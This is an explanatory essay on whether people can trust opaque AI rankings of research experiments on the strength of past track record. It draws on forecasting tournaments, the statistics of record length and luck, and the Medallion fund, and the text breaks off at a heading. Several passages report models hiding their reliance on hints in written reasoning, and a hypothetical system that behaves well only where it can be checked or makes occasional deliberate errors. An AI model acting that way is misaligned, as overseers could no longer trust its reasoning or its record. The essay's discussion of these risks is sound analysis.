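# Trusting unexplained research choices on the strength of past track record

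## What does it mean to trust an unexplained research choice?

Research produces more ideas than anyone can test, so someone has to choose among them. For most of the history of science, a person or committee made the choice and could give reasons when asked. AI systems now make some of these choices. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes how the company hands a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) lists ranking research ideas among the tasks such systems could help with. If earlier rankings turned out well, should people follow a new one that nobody can explain? Investors and doctors faced versions of this question long before AI researchers did.

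Suppose a laboratory that trains machine-learning models has fifty proposed experiments and computing time for five, and an AI system ranks the proposals. Over the past year the staff ran the system's top picks alongside some of their own, and the system's picks improved the models more often. This month its top pick is a proposal that every senior researcher had placed near the bottom. The staff understand the proposal but cannot find out why the system ranked it above the other forty-nine. A wrong pick matters because, as *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) explains, new ideas are easy to come up with but training runs are slow, and researchers spend much of their time and computing power on experiments that they later discard.

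A *research choice* is a decision about which question, experiment or project gets time and money next, and *research taste* is skill at making research choices that turn out well. The *chooser* is whoever or whatever decides, such as a scientist, a grant committee or an AI system. The laboratory's system is *opaque*, meaning it gives no reasons that the people relying on it can follow and check. It is also *outcome-trained*, meaning its developers rewarded it for how its choices turned out rather than for imitating experts' judgments. Such training could give it better taste than the staff have, but it also means the system's preferences need not match any reason a researcher would recognize. Its *track record* is its past choices and how each turned out.

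If the staff run the top-ranked experiment without judging its merits themselves, they *defer* to the system. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, is mostly about the extreme case of deference, in which AI systems do nearly all the work of building their successors, managing risks and setting strategy. It also describes deference on single tasks, where people keep control of the rest. The laboratory's case is of this more limited kind, because the system picks the experiment but people run it and read the result.

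### Three kinds of missing explanation

Sometimes the chooser gives no reasons at all, as when a model outputs only fifty scores. This also happens, less obviously, when an AI agent makes research choices in the middle of a long job and nobody notices. For *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who use such agents on jobs lasting from under half an hour to more than 19 hours. All 12 had trouble recovering what the agent had decided and why. *Atlas* describes an agent that works overnight on why a prompting technique helps on some tests and not on others. By morning it has processed more than 120 papers and run 46 experiments. It has also narrowed six families of models to two and adopted a scoring threshold that throws out partly correct answers. Either decision could change the findings, and the researcher would have to search hours of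 transcript to find them. A better display can help. Fourteen researchers each reviewed one finished run in an ordinary chat workspace and another in a workspace that draws the run as a tree of directions taken and dropped. They reported a clearer view of the agent's decisions with the tree, though these self-ratings don't show whether they had understood the decisions correctly.

In other cases the reasons exist, but the people who need them cannot fully understand them. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, points out that most people are in this position with specialists. A doctor can explain a diagnosis only up to a point, beyond which the patient would need something like medical training. Patients defer anyway, and Ross thinks this is reasonable and ethical. Ross takes it as a template for using opaque AI, arguing that people want transparency mainly as a sign of trustworthiness, so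 other evidence of trustworthiness could replace it. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) objects that when a patient defers to a doctor, someone in the community still understands the reasons, and others can question and challenge that person and hold them to account. There may be no such person for an AI system's argument. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that AI systems doing safety research may produce arguments that humans cannot evaluate, and that their mistakes will be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

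A model can also give clear, sensible reasons that had little to do with its choice. Many language models write out a chain of thought, a passage of step-by-step reasoning, before they answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers put a hint to the answer in the question. Models frequently follow the hint without mentioning it in their written reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a result from Chen and colleagues (2025) that reasoning models mention their reliance on the hint less than 20% of the time. However, there is also evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. It is hard to say in advance whether ranking fifty experiments is such a task. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), the steps in a real explanation must make a causal difference, the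 conclusion must depend on them, and they must disclose every critical cause.

Suppose the laboratory's system writes that the winning proposal tests a neglected variable, when the proposal actually scored well because its wording resembled that of past successful proposals. The staff find the explanation convincing and run the experiment. They believe they have judged the proposal on its merits, but they have unknowingly deferred to the system. A score without an explanation is safer in this one respect, because the staff would know that the system's track record is their only reason to trust the choice.

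### The argument from past success

The laboratory can still argue from the track record even if it has no explanation, but each step of that argument raises a separate question.

1. The system's past research choices succeeded. (How well have AI systems chosen research so far, and how can anyone score a choice when results take years?)
2. They succeeded through skill and not luck. (How many scored choices does it take to tell the two apart?)
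3. The next choices resemble the past ones. (When does a good record stop applying?)
4. The laboratory can afford the system's errors. (Can a clean record rule out a rare disaster?)
5. So the laboratory should defer to the system's next choice. (If one of the premises is shaky, what safeguards can replace an explanation?)

People already rely on track records when they trust Medallion, a trading fund that has acted on price patterns its own staff could not explain, or drugs that doctors prescribe without knowing how they work.

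The online essay *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* offers a version for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. It argues that a developer should defer to a process that "yields better conclusions than humans would otherwise arrive at", even if its advice is imperfect. As a check, developers could withhold all training data from after 2020, then see whether the system forecasts events better than people do and finds the key results that researchers have since published.

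The comparison with people matters for the first premise because a success rate of one in three is excellent if the staff manage one in ten and poor if they manage one in two. The laboratory knows which is true only because it also ran some experiments that the system had not ranked at the top.

The essay concedes that the plan fails if the system is pursuing some other goal and merely appears to seek the truth. A commenter argued that a system able to tell original research from work that people know how to evaluate may behave well only on the latter, in which case its record would not show how it chooses in original research. The commenter also argued that good average performance means little if the system can still get away with an occasional mistake, deliberate or not. A laboratory could establish beyond doubt that its system chose well for a year and still have no answer to either objection.

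### Trying an idea and accepting it

The argument's conclusion is weaker than it may sound, because the laboratory only has to decide whether to try an idea, and it can do that without believing the idea. Philosophers of science distinguish *pursuit*, working on an idea to see whether it holds up, from *acceptance*, treating it as established knowledge. Pursuit ordinarily needs less support. Minimal plausibility is often enough, and scientists sometimes have good reason to pursue an idea they know is false, for instance because the work will improve a modeling technique.

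Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris (2025), in *How deep learning can justify pursuit, and why it matters*, put this into a simple model:

worth of pursuit = expected epistemic value − expected practical cost

Pursuit can end in three ways: the researchers accept the idea, reject it or remain undecided. Each ending has an epistemic value V, its contribution to what the researchers want to know, and a probability Pr, given that they pursue the idea. So

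expected epistemic value = V(accept) × Pr(accept) + V(reject) × Pr(reject) + V(undecided) × Pr(undecided)

The expected practical cost has the same form, with the time, labor and money that each ending takes in place of its value.

Suppose a project costs 2 units and returns 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. With a 2% chance of success, its expected value is 0.02 × 100 − 2 = 0, so the laboratory gains nothing on average by trying it. With a 5% chance, the expected value is 0.05 × 100 − 2 = 3. A ranking can move the laboratory from a 2% project to a 5% one, though it doesn't change either project's chance of success. A chooser that does this reliably is worth following even though 19 of every 20 of its picks fail, whereas nobody would accept a hypothesis that had a 5% probability of being true. If a clear failure is also worth 1 unit because it closes off a dead end, the expected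 value of the 5% project rises to 3.95.

The subtraction requires someone to measure knowledge and money on the same scale. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues deliberately leave the epistemic values open because they depend on the researchers' goals. Whether to pursue a project also depends on the alternatives. If there is only enough computing time for five of fifty experiments, a project worth 3 units should still lose its place to one worth 6.

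The philosopher Eamon Duede argued in 2023 that an AI system's good performance on held-out data, examples kept back from training, is enough to make its suggestions worth pursuing. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues think this view is promising but incomplete. A model can do well on held-out data by relying on superficial patterns, and it can fail when conditions change. In practice, scientists also use their knowledge of the subject. Biologists who work with AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, compare its output with what they know about how proteins fold before they build on it.

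That second support is much weaker in the laboratory's case. The staff can read the system's top-ranked proposal and check that it isn't absurd, but their background knowledge is what led them to rank it near the bottom. If they veto every pick that looks unpromising to them, they reject the picks where the system's ranking differs from theirs, and those are the only ones where consulting it could help.

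The difference between pursuing an idea and accepting it also weakens a common complaint about AI in science. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) compares opaque AI to a chess engine: "We trust the move because the engine wins, not because we understand it." The fear is that science will fill up with theories that predict well but that no human can argue about, extend or see the limits of. This is a serious objection to accepting such theories, but a weaker one to running an experiment that an opaque system picked, because people can still examine the result in the usual ways. They don't get the reason for choosing that experiment, though, which a junior researcher might have learned from.

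Trials that take few resources also carry a risk. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues warn of "illusions of pursuitworthiness", in which AI leads scientists to think an idea is more worth pursuing than it is. They describe three forms, any one of which could eliminate the 3 units in the worked example.

- Spurious plausibility inflates the chance of success. AlphaFold, for example, has sometimes predicted a stable shape for a stretch of protein that has none. If the 5% project is really a 2% project, its worth is back to 0.
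- Illusory fertility inflates the payoff: the idea looks as though it will open up new work, and does not. If success would bring 40 units and not 100, the worth is 0.05 × 40 − 2, again 0. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues call this risk more speculative, though they cite a finding that AI-generated ideas in language research looked less fruitful than experts' ideas once researchers had carried them out.
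- Efficiency traps hide part of the cost. Scientists pursue weak ideas because trying them is quick, or neglect slower work that they will need later. Some structural biologists want continued research on how proteins fold for this reason, even though AI already predicts the folded shapes. If the follow-up work brings the true cost to 5 units, nothing is left of the gain.

A track record guards against some of these problems better than others. Failed experiments expose an inflated chance of success fairly soon. An inflated payoff becomes clear only after other researchers have had time to build on the result or ignore it. An efficiency trap may never appear in a record that scores projects one by one, because the loss is work that nobody did.

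### What a layperson can learn from a record

Whoever assesses the track record may know far less than the chooser. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He lists five sources of evidence: the arguments the experts give, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records.

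Most of the list is little help with an opaque AI system. The novice has no arguments to use. Agreement from a second AI system may also be worth little. Goldman uses probabilities to show that once one expert has endorsed a claim, a second endorsement adds evidence only if the second expert is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. A guru's devoted followers agree either way, so even a thousand of them add no evidence to the guru's own endorsement. AI systems may come close to this, since *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* predicts that their outputs will be more correlated than those of human researchers because they share weights, data and training processes. Appraisal by human experts can fail where the system disagrees with them. For example, Anthropic has built a test of research taste that scores models mainly by their agreement with experienced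 researchers, so the score can't show whether a model is right when it departs from their judgment. Information about interests, such as the developer's profit from the system's use, gives the novice reason for caution but doesn't measure the system's skill.

That leaves track records, which Goldman thinks may be the novice's best evidence. He argues that novices can check an expert's past answers even if they couldn't have answered the questions themselves, because a statement that a layperson can't verify at one time may be easy to verify at another. In 2000 hardly anyone could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone in the street there will be able to tell. Similarly, a car owner who has no idea what is wrong can still see that the car runs after the mechanic has worked on it. Someone who repeatedly predicts such things correctly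 presumably has information or a method that the novice lacks, and the novice can conclude this without learning what the method is.

Goldman adds that success is unlikely to come from lucky guesses when there are very many possible answers. A doctor who names the right medicine chooses from tens of thousands, and the engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the moon had indefinitely many sequences of steps to choose from. Luck is harder to rule out when someone ranks research proposals. If ten of the laboratory's fifty proposals would work, a random pick succeeds one time in five, so a short run of successes is weak evidence of skill.

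Goldman admits that a novice can only occasionally find out the records of the experts in a dispute; a juror, for example, cannot leave the courtroom to research the witnesses. Huang, in *Track Records*, adds that laypeople see only a fraction of what a scientist has believed and usually cannot assess even that fraction. Huang then removes both obstacles in a computer simulation. Simulated scientists toss a coin to estimate its bias, and each can see exactly how well every other has predicted past tosses. In one version, they also shift their own estimates toward those of the colleagues with the best records. That community was less accurate, and worse at recognizing its real experts, because it settled too early on the opinions of a few. Research is very different from coin tossing, but the same mechanism could apply, since a staff that learns to share the system's preferences no longer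 provides an independent comparison for the system's record.

The hardest cases are those in which a layperson can never judge the outcome. The laboratory's director can see whether a model's test score went up. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* distinguishes empirical work of this sort, which people have a good record of evaluating, from conceptual work, which is checked mainly by people thinking about it. Specialists may be the only people who can judge whether a new theoretical framework was worth a year's effort, even long after the year is over. The director must then ask them, and if they disagree, the director again has to decide which expert to believe. If they agree, their verdict still depends on the human judgment that the system was supposed to improve on.

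## How many scored choices separate skill from luck?

A run of good results may be luck, even when anyone can check the outcomes. Forecasting is the best field for studying how long a record must be to rule out luck, because its questions have deadlines and public answers, and one person can answer hundreds of them. Research choices are harder to score, so the record length needed in forecasting is close to a best case for research.

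### The Brier score

A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance is neither simply right nor simply wrong when it rains. The *Brier score* is the squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (p − o)², averaged over all forecasts

Suppose the laboratory's system gives three experiments a probability of success.

- It gives the first 80%, and the experiment works: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
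- It gives the second 30%, and the experiment fails: (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09.
- It gives the third 60%, and the experiment fails: (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36.

The average is 0.49 / 3, or about 0.163. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Some studies also add the squared gap for the event not happening, which doubles every score. On that scale, *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) gives 0.125 to a 75% forecast of something that happened, while the formula above gives 0.0625.

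Squaring the gap makes honesty the best policy. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but states p, the score they should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the first term depends on what they state, and it is zero only when p equals q. Someone who believes 70% and states 70% expects a score of 0.21. If they exaggerate to 90% they expect 0.25, and if they claim certainty they expect 0.30. Statisticians call such a rule *strictly proper*. The gap without the square is not strictly proper, because the same person would expect 0.42 for stating 70% and only 0.30 for claiming certainty. A developer who trained a forecasting system on it would teach the system to exaggerate.

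The other term, q(1 − q), measures how hard the question is. Even a perfect forecaster averages a score of 0.25 on events with a true chance of 50%, compared with 0.0475 on events with a true chance of 5%. Two forecasters' raw scores are therefore comparable only if they answered the same questions. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, adjust for this by comparing each person's score with the scores of everyone else who answered the question. Very unlikely events are a separate problem because the score barely changes between a forecast of 1% and one of 0.1%.

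### The Good Judgment Project

The best evidence that forecasting skill lasts comes from a series of tournaments that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began in the early 2010s. Competing university groups put probabilities on questions about elections, conflicts, disease and the economy. The Good Judgment Project, run by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes how the project recruited thousands of online volunteers, combined their forecasts and pushed the combined probabilities closer to 0 or 1. The project also randomly assigned people to conditions such as training in probabilistic reasoning or working in a team, to find out what improved accuracy.

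Each year the project took the top 2% of its volunteers, called them *superforecasters* and put them in teams together. According to *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023), the project chose them only by their rank at the end of a season, which lasted about nine months and had more than 100 questions.

*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that superforecasters stayed highly accurate two years in a row, over hundreds of questions on many topics. If luck had put them at the top, most would have dropped back toward the average in the next season. Commoncog's *How the Superforecasters Do It* puts the share who kept their status from one year to the next at about 70%. If rank were pure luck, only about 2% would make the top 2% again. Some of their lasting success may be due to teamwork, because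 the project's own experiments found that people forecast better in teams than alone, but skill could still account for much of the gap between 2% and 70%.

Past scores also did better than written reasons at identifying good forecasters. Atanasov and Himmelstein collected more than 40 possible signs of skill from over 20 papers and sorted them into five groups, ranked roughly by how closely they correlate with accuracy. Measures based on past accuracy come first, followed by agreement with other forecasters' consensus. Behavior, which includes how often people update their forecasts and how they write their reasons, is third. Psychological tests are fourth, and expertise, such as degrees and publications, is last.

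Forecasters' written reasons contain some information about their accuracy. Karvetski and colleagues used software to analyze the reasons and found that top forecasters more often compared the question with similar past cases and weighed opposing views. When the tournament asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range missile by September 2019, one person speculated that Kim goes to great lengths for attention when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last known launch of that kind was in 2017, which is the sort of comparison with past cases that was associated with accuracy. However, the software measured features of the text, and nobody judged whether the arguments were good. The finding that past scores predict accuracy better than written reasons therefore applies more to the style of the reasons than to what an expert reader could learn from the arguments.

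Style is probably an even weaker sign of skill in AI systems, because a developer can ask for it. Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments for AI systems, used the same prompt to tell 65 of its own bots to describe the status quo, one way the event could happen and one way it could fail to happen, and to put extra weight on the status quo. All 65 were therefore told to reason somewhat like a superforecaster, yet some were clearly more accurate than others. If the laboratory can have only its system's past scores or its explanations, the evidence from forecasting favors the scores.

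### AI forecasters in late 2026

AI systems have recently caught up with the best human forecasters, or come very close. The main test is ForecastBench, which the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute runs. Epoch AI notes that its questions cover only events whose outcomes nobody knows yet, so a model can't have learned the answers in training. Half of the questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, where a price or crowd estimate serves as a probability. The other half come from databases of things like stock prices and economic statistics.

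In autumn 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model in its sample, against 0.081 for superforecasters, and projected that AI would match them in late 2026. Soon afterwards, the investment firm Bridgewater reported that its system already had. In that system, described in *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), several AI agents search the news independently, a supervising agent looks into their disagreements, and a final statistical step corrects the models' tendency to stay too close to 50%. On 498 ForecastBench questions, the system scored 0.1076 and the superforecasters 0.1110, a difference that chance could easily explain. On a harder set from busy prediction markets, it scored 0.1258, behind the market price at 0.1106, although a combination of the two beat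 either alone.

Bridgewater's main tests used questions whose answers were already public, so the system could have found an answer while searching. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of search results leaked later information. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives this risk as the reason to distrust claims of parity that rest on such tests.

But newer results on unresolved questions point the same way. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For Cassi's system the p-value was 0.41, so a gap at least as large would appear by chance 41% of the time if the two were equally accurate. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

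Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from a single round in July 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the Forecasting Research Institute also lists the old baseline among its own caveats. Good Judgment also suspects that some systems mostly copy market prices. In an earlier test, GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given.

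ForecastBench's published scores also need care because they can change when the forecasts don't. The index gives 100 for perfect forecasts and 50 for always saying 50%. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that Cassi's system scored 76.6 on market questions in August 2026 and the superforecasters scored 75.6. The superforecasters had scored 80.3 in April, and their forecasts had not changed since 2024. Their score fell because the index includes the average difficulty of the whole pool of questions, which had risen.

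Metaculus avoids the old baseline by having ten professional forecasters answer the same new questions as the bots each season, without the bots seeing their answers. It then compares the professionals as a team with a team of the ten best bots. The bot team trailed by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 points in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points that summer, with a p-value of 0.935. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

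The best AI systems are thus about as accurate as the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, most of which resolve within months. A research choice is closer to a conditional question, such as whether a model will improve if the laboratory runs a certain experiment. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier AI systems had done significantly worse on conditional questions, and that experts still place them below top superforecasters on these questions. People and AI systems are also weak at forecasting AI progress, the subject of the laboratory's experiments.

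### How long a record has to be

Suppose the laboratory's system repeatedly predicts which of two proposals will do better, and the staff run both to check. A system with no skill would be right half the time on average, and its hit rate over n independent choices would have a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. After 100 choices that is 5 percentage points, so about 95% of systems with no skill would score between 40% and 60%. A system whose true hit rate is 55% would usually score in that range too.

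A standard test limits the risk of mistaking a coin-flipper for a chooser with a real advantage or disadvantage to 5%. To pass it, the observed hit rate has to be 1.96 standard deviations away from 50%. The laboratory also wants a skilled system to pass most of the time, say 80%, and for that the system's true hit rate must be another 0.84 standard deviations further out. That makes 2.8 in all, so

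n ≈ (2.8 × 0.5 / edge)² = (1.4 / edge)²

where the edge is the true hit rate minus 50%.

| True hit rate | Independent choices needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | about 4,900 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 60% | about 190 |
| 64% | about 100 |
| 75% | about 30 |

Halving the edge quadruples the number of scored choices needed to separate skill from luck. A large edge shows up within months, but confirming a small but still worthwhile one can take longer than the system stays in use.

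The laboratory's real comparison is harder because it must also estimate its staff's success rate. If 30% of the system's picks work and 20% of the staff's do, the same test needs about 290 picks from each. At five picks from each per month, that would take almost five years, and the developer would probably have replaced the system by then.

The same arithmetic shows why it is hard to tell whether bots or professionals forecast better. Metaculus's spring tournament compared them on 99 questions, and the 95% confidence interval for the bots' score ran from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 points ahead. If the professionals' true lead is 1.25 points, detecting it with the same 80% reliability would take about 1,650 questions, or about seventeen tournaments of that size. The lack of a statistically significant difference doesn't prove that the two sides are equal, but the interval excludes anything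 like the 20-point gap of the year before.

### When a hundred choices count as nine

These numbers assume that each choice is a separate test of the chooser. If the choices tend to succeed or fail together, the record contains less information than its length suggests. Where every pair of outcomes has the same correlation ρ, the *effective sample size* is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If 100 choices have a pairwise correlation (ρ) of 0.1, they provide about as much evidence as nine independent choices (100 / 10.9). Adding more choices of the same kind hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent choices can never exceed 1/ρ, which is ten here.

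Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports that, on the day before the election, superforecasters had a better average Brier score on 16 races than the prediction market Polymarket, 0.086 to 0.101. (The figures assume a Democratic win in Alaska, where votes were still being counted.) But the superforecasters had been more confident than the market about the Democrats in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, and the Democrats won all three. One correct view about the national mood could account for much of the lead. If the outcomes had a correlation of 0.3, the 16 races would count as about three independent ones.

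Large tests can also contain fewer independent questions than their size suggests. Bridgewater's harder set has 1,610 questions, but Alur and colleagues made them by asking about 322 markets on five dates each. If the results for each market have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, its five questions count as about 1.2 independent questions, and the whole set counts as about 380. That estimate is generous because it treats the markets as independent, although they all resolved within the same two months of 2025.

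Research choices are often more closely related than this. If the laboratory's system favored experiments on cleaner training data, and data cleaning happened to work well on that year's model, then dozens of successes would be evidence of only one good choice. The staff would need to see the system succeed with different kinds of experiments, preferably on different models, before counting each success as separate evidence.

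### Records measured in money

Hit rates ignore how much each choice gains or loses. Investors account for this with the *Sharpe ratio*, a fund's average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of those returns. A fund that beats the safe return by 5% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 10%, has a ratio of 0.5.

The uncertainty in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of years. Dividing the average by that uncertainty gives the t-statistic, the usual measure of whether a result stands out from chance:

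t ≈ Sharpe ratio × √years

A t-statistic of 1.96 meets the same 5% standard as before. A fund with a ratio of 0.5 therefore needs (1.96 / 0.5)², or about 15 years, to reach it, while a fund with a ratio of 1 needs about four years and a fund with a ratio of 2 needs about one. These figures are optimistic, because a fund with exactly that much skill would still miss the threshold half the time. For an 80% chance of passing, the fund with a ratio of 0.5 needs 31 years. The laboratory can use the same rule, counting picks instead of years, if it measures how much each experiment improves its models.

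The rule works best when returns follow a bell curve. Many strategies instead earn small, steady gains and occasionally lose a great deal, so their records look excellent until the first crash. In 2012 the financial researchers David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado published a formula for the *minimum track record length* that allows for this:

minimum length = 1 + [1 − skewness × S + (kurtosis − 1)/4 × S²] × (z / (S − S\*))²

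S is the Sharpe ratio per period, such as a month, and S\* is the ratio the fund has to beat, often zero. The threshold z is 1.96 for the standard used so far. Skewness is negative when large losses are more common than large gains, and kurtosis measures how often extreme results occur (3 for a bell curve). With monthly returns and a yearly ratio of 0.5, the minimum is about 15.6 years if returns follow a bell curve. With a skewness of −2 and a kurtosis of 10, it rises to about 20.6 years.

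### Picking the best of many records

All of this assumes that the investor or laboratory had one chooser in mind before looking at its record. People more often look at many records and pick the best. If 1,024 people each try to call ten fair coin flips, on average one of them will get all ten right by luck, and that person's record will look impressive by itself.

It is often hard to know how many people tried, because those who lost money usually don't talk about it publicly. In Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), one startup founder says his AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. A gambler who makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of doing that, whatever the strategy. The result is strong evidence of skill if a few hundred people tried, but much weaker evidence if 100,000 did. Another founder told Alexander that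 his company was beating the stock market by 25%, which Alexander notes could be luck.

*Do Hedge Funds Deliver Alpha?* (Kosowski and colleagues, 2005) compares the best records among thousands of hedge funds with simulations of what luck alone would produce. It measures each fund's *alpha*, the part of its return that its exposure to known market risks doesn't explain. The funds with the highest alphas were indistinguishable from lucky ones, because many had erratic returns that made the estimates unreliable. When Kosowski and colleagues ranked funds by alpha relative to its uncertainty, luck could not explain the top performers, and good performance tended to last into the following year. A laboratory that compares several AI systems should likewise distrust the highest average if it comes from a few erratic results.

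Some track records never reach the public. Fund companies often run new funds on their own money first and look for outside investors only if the results are good. An AI developer can similarly test many versions of a chooser in private and publish only the best one's record.

In 2014, Bailey and López de Prado proposed a correction called the *deflated Sharpe ratio*. It compares the best of N records with the best result expected if none of the choosers had any skill, instead of with zero. The best of 10 unskilled records has an expected t-statistic of about 1.6, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.3. After four years, the best of 100 worthless funds would show a Sharpe ratio of nearly 1.3, which would look highly significant to anyone who didn't know about the other 99. The correction works only if N includes the versions the developer abandoned.

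ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by August 2026, so a lucky one could stand out there too. Dominus compared each of them with the market price. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 did worse than the market and none did better. Without the correction, Cassi's system and the superforecasters did better. But 90 of the 527 could plausibly have been as good as the market, and about two of those 90 would look better by chance alone. Dominus still takes both results seriously because other people had named the two forecasters beforehand. This reason is stronger for the superforecasters, because the Forecasting Research Institute had singled out Cassi's system for its high rank on the same leaderboard.

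A simpler remedy than any formula is to choose the winner on one set of results and score it on another. The Good Judgment Project picked superforecasters on one season's questions and then tracked how they did on the next season's. If the laboratory tries 100 versions of its system on last year's experiments and keeps the best, that version's success rate for last year is an inflated estimate, but the experiments the laboratory runs after the choice are a fair test.

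### Why research takes longer

Forecasting tournaments weight every question equally, but in research a few large successes can account for most of the value, so a chooser's average return takes many picks to become reliable. In the earlier example, a project with a 5% chance of returning 100 units was worth running, while one with a 2% chance only broke even. A chooser whose picks all have a 5% chance of success still has a 36% chance of no successes in its first 20 picks. Telling it apart from a chooser whose picks have a 2% chance takes roughly 230 picks, even if every payoff is the same size and arrives immediately. Many research payoffs take years to become clear.

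A short record can even favor the worse chooser. Suppose a cautious system picks experiments that work half the time and are worth 1 unit when they do, an average of 0.5 units per pick. A bold system's picks work 1% of the time and are worth 100 units when they do, an average of 1 unit. After 50 picks each, there is a 61% chance that the bold system has had no successes and is behind, even though its picks are worth twice as much on average. After 300 picks each, the chance that it is behind is still about one in five.

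The usual statistics can't fix this from the record alone. Until the bold system's first success, its record contains only zeros and gives no sign of the large benefit that makes its picks worth having. If the laboratory counted successes and ignored their size, it would get a clear answer within a few dozen picks, but that answer would always favor the cautious system.

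## Why do trading funds act on signals they cannot explain?

The Medallion fund is the best-known example of people betting on patterns they can't explain. It is a hedge fund run by Renaissance Technologies, a firm founded by Jim Simons, a mathematician and former code breaker. In *The Man Who Solved the Market*, Zuckerman (2023) puts the fund's average return since 1988 at 66% a year before fees and its total trading gains at more than $100 billion. The fund had no losing years before fees from 1988 to 2018. After fees, which were among the highest in the industry, investors earned about 39% a year.

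Medallion's computers trade on *signals*, patterns in the data that predict slightly better than chance which way a price will move. Reading the Markets' *Mallaby, More Money Than God* (2010) describes how Henry Laufer, a mathematician at the firm, examined thousands of price reactions to thousands of events and found that certain sequences of movements turned up in slightly more than half of the cases. A Wealth of Common Sense's *Non-Intuitive Lessons From the Man Who Solved the Market* quotes Zuckerman's report that by 1997 more than half of the signals the staff were discovering were "nonintuitive", meaning the staff couldn't fully understand them.

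The staff knew that a signal had worked but often didn't know why. The laboratory has even less information, because its system produces a ranking without showing the pattern behind it.

### Why an obvious signal may be worth less

Robert Mercer, who later became co-chief executive of Renaissance Technologies, suggested that signals nobody can explain are worth having because competitors are less likely to find them. In Sebastian Mallaby's history of hedge funds, quoted in RealClearMarkets' *God and Renaissance Technologies' Black Box* (2010), Mercer says that signals the firm had traded for fifteen years "make no sense. Otherwise someone else would have found them." He and his colleague Peter Brown had come from IBM, where they built translation software that learned from paired French and English records of Canada's parliament, without grammar rules.

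A price pattern stops making money once many traders know about it, because their trades move the price until the opportunity is gone. Analysts look first for patterns they have some reason to expect, so those disappear first. The patterns left for a firm with better data and mathematics are more likely to be strange.

This doesn't make a strange pattern likely to be real. Mercer also said the firm would want a lot of evidence for a theory about the phases of Venus. Suppose that only 10 of 1,000 strange patterns are real. A test at the usual 5% level passes about 50 useless patterns, and if it also passes 8 of the 10 real ones, only about one in seven of the patterns that pass is real. If the researchers instead had good reasons to expect each of the 1,000 patterns, and 200 were real, the same test would pass 160 real patterns and 40 useless ones, so four in five of those that pass would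 be real.

To trust the strange patterns as much as the expected ones, the researchers need a test that passes only one useless pattern in 500. That test needs about twice as much data to catch the same share of real patterns, so in this example a good reason to expect a pattern helps about as much as doubling the data. A firm with plenty of data can do without the reason, as long as it counts every pattern it tried.

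People who know Renaissance disagree about the extent to which it traded on signals it could not explain. Mallaby told RealClearMarkets that the firm would trade without an intuitive explanation but was more comfortable with one, because it reduced the risk of mistaking a quirk of past data for a lasting pattern. Robert Frey of Renaissance said that a signal "can't just be statistically valid". Scott Locklin, a skeptic, said that trading on relationships nobody can explain is a way to lose all your money in two weeks.

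The staff had a general idea of why such patterns might exist, though it didn't explain why any particular one worked. One researcher told Zuckerman that they were modeling human behavior, which is most predictable when people are under stress. Simons thought the losers on the other side of their trades were mostly fellow speculators who traded too often.

Explanations of price movements can be wrong. A Renaissance employee once mistakenly bought five times as many wheat contracts as intended, pushing up the price. The next day, analysts and the financial press blamed the rise on a poor harvest.

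### What took the place of an explanation

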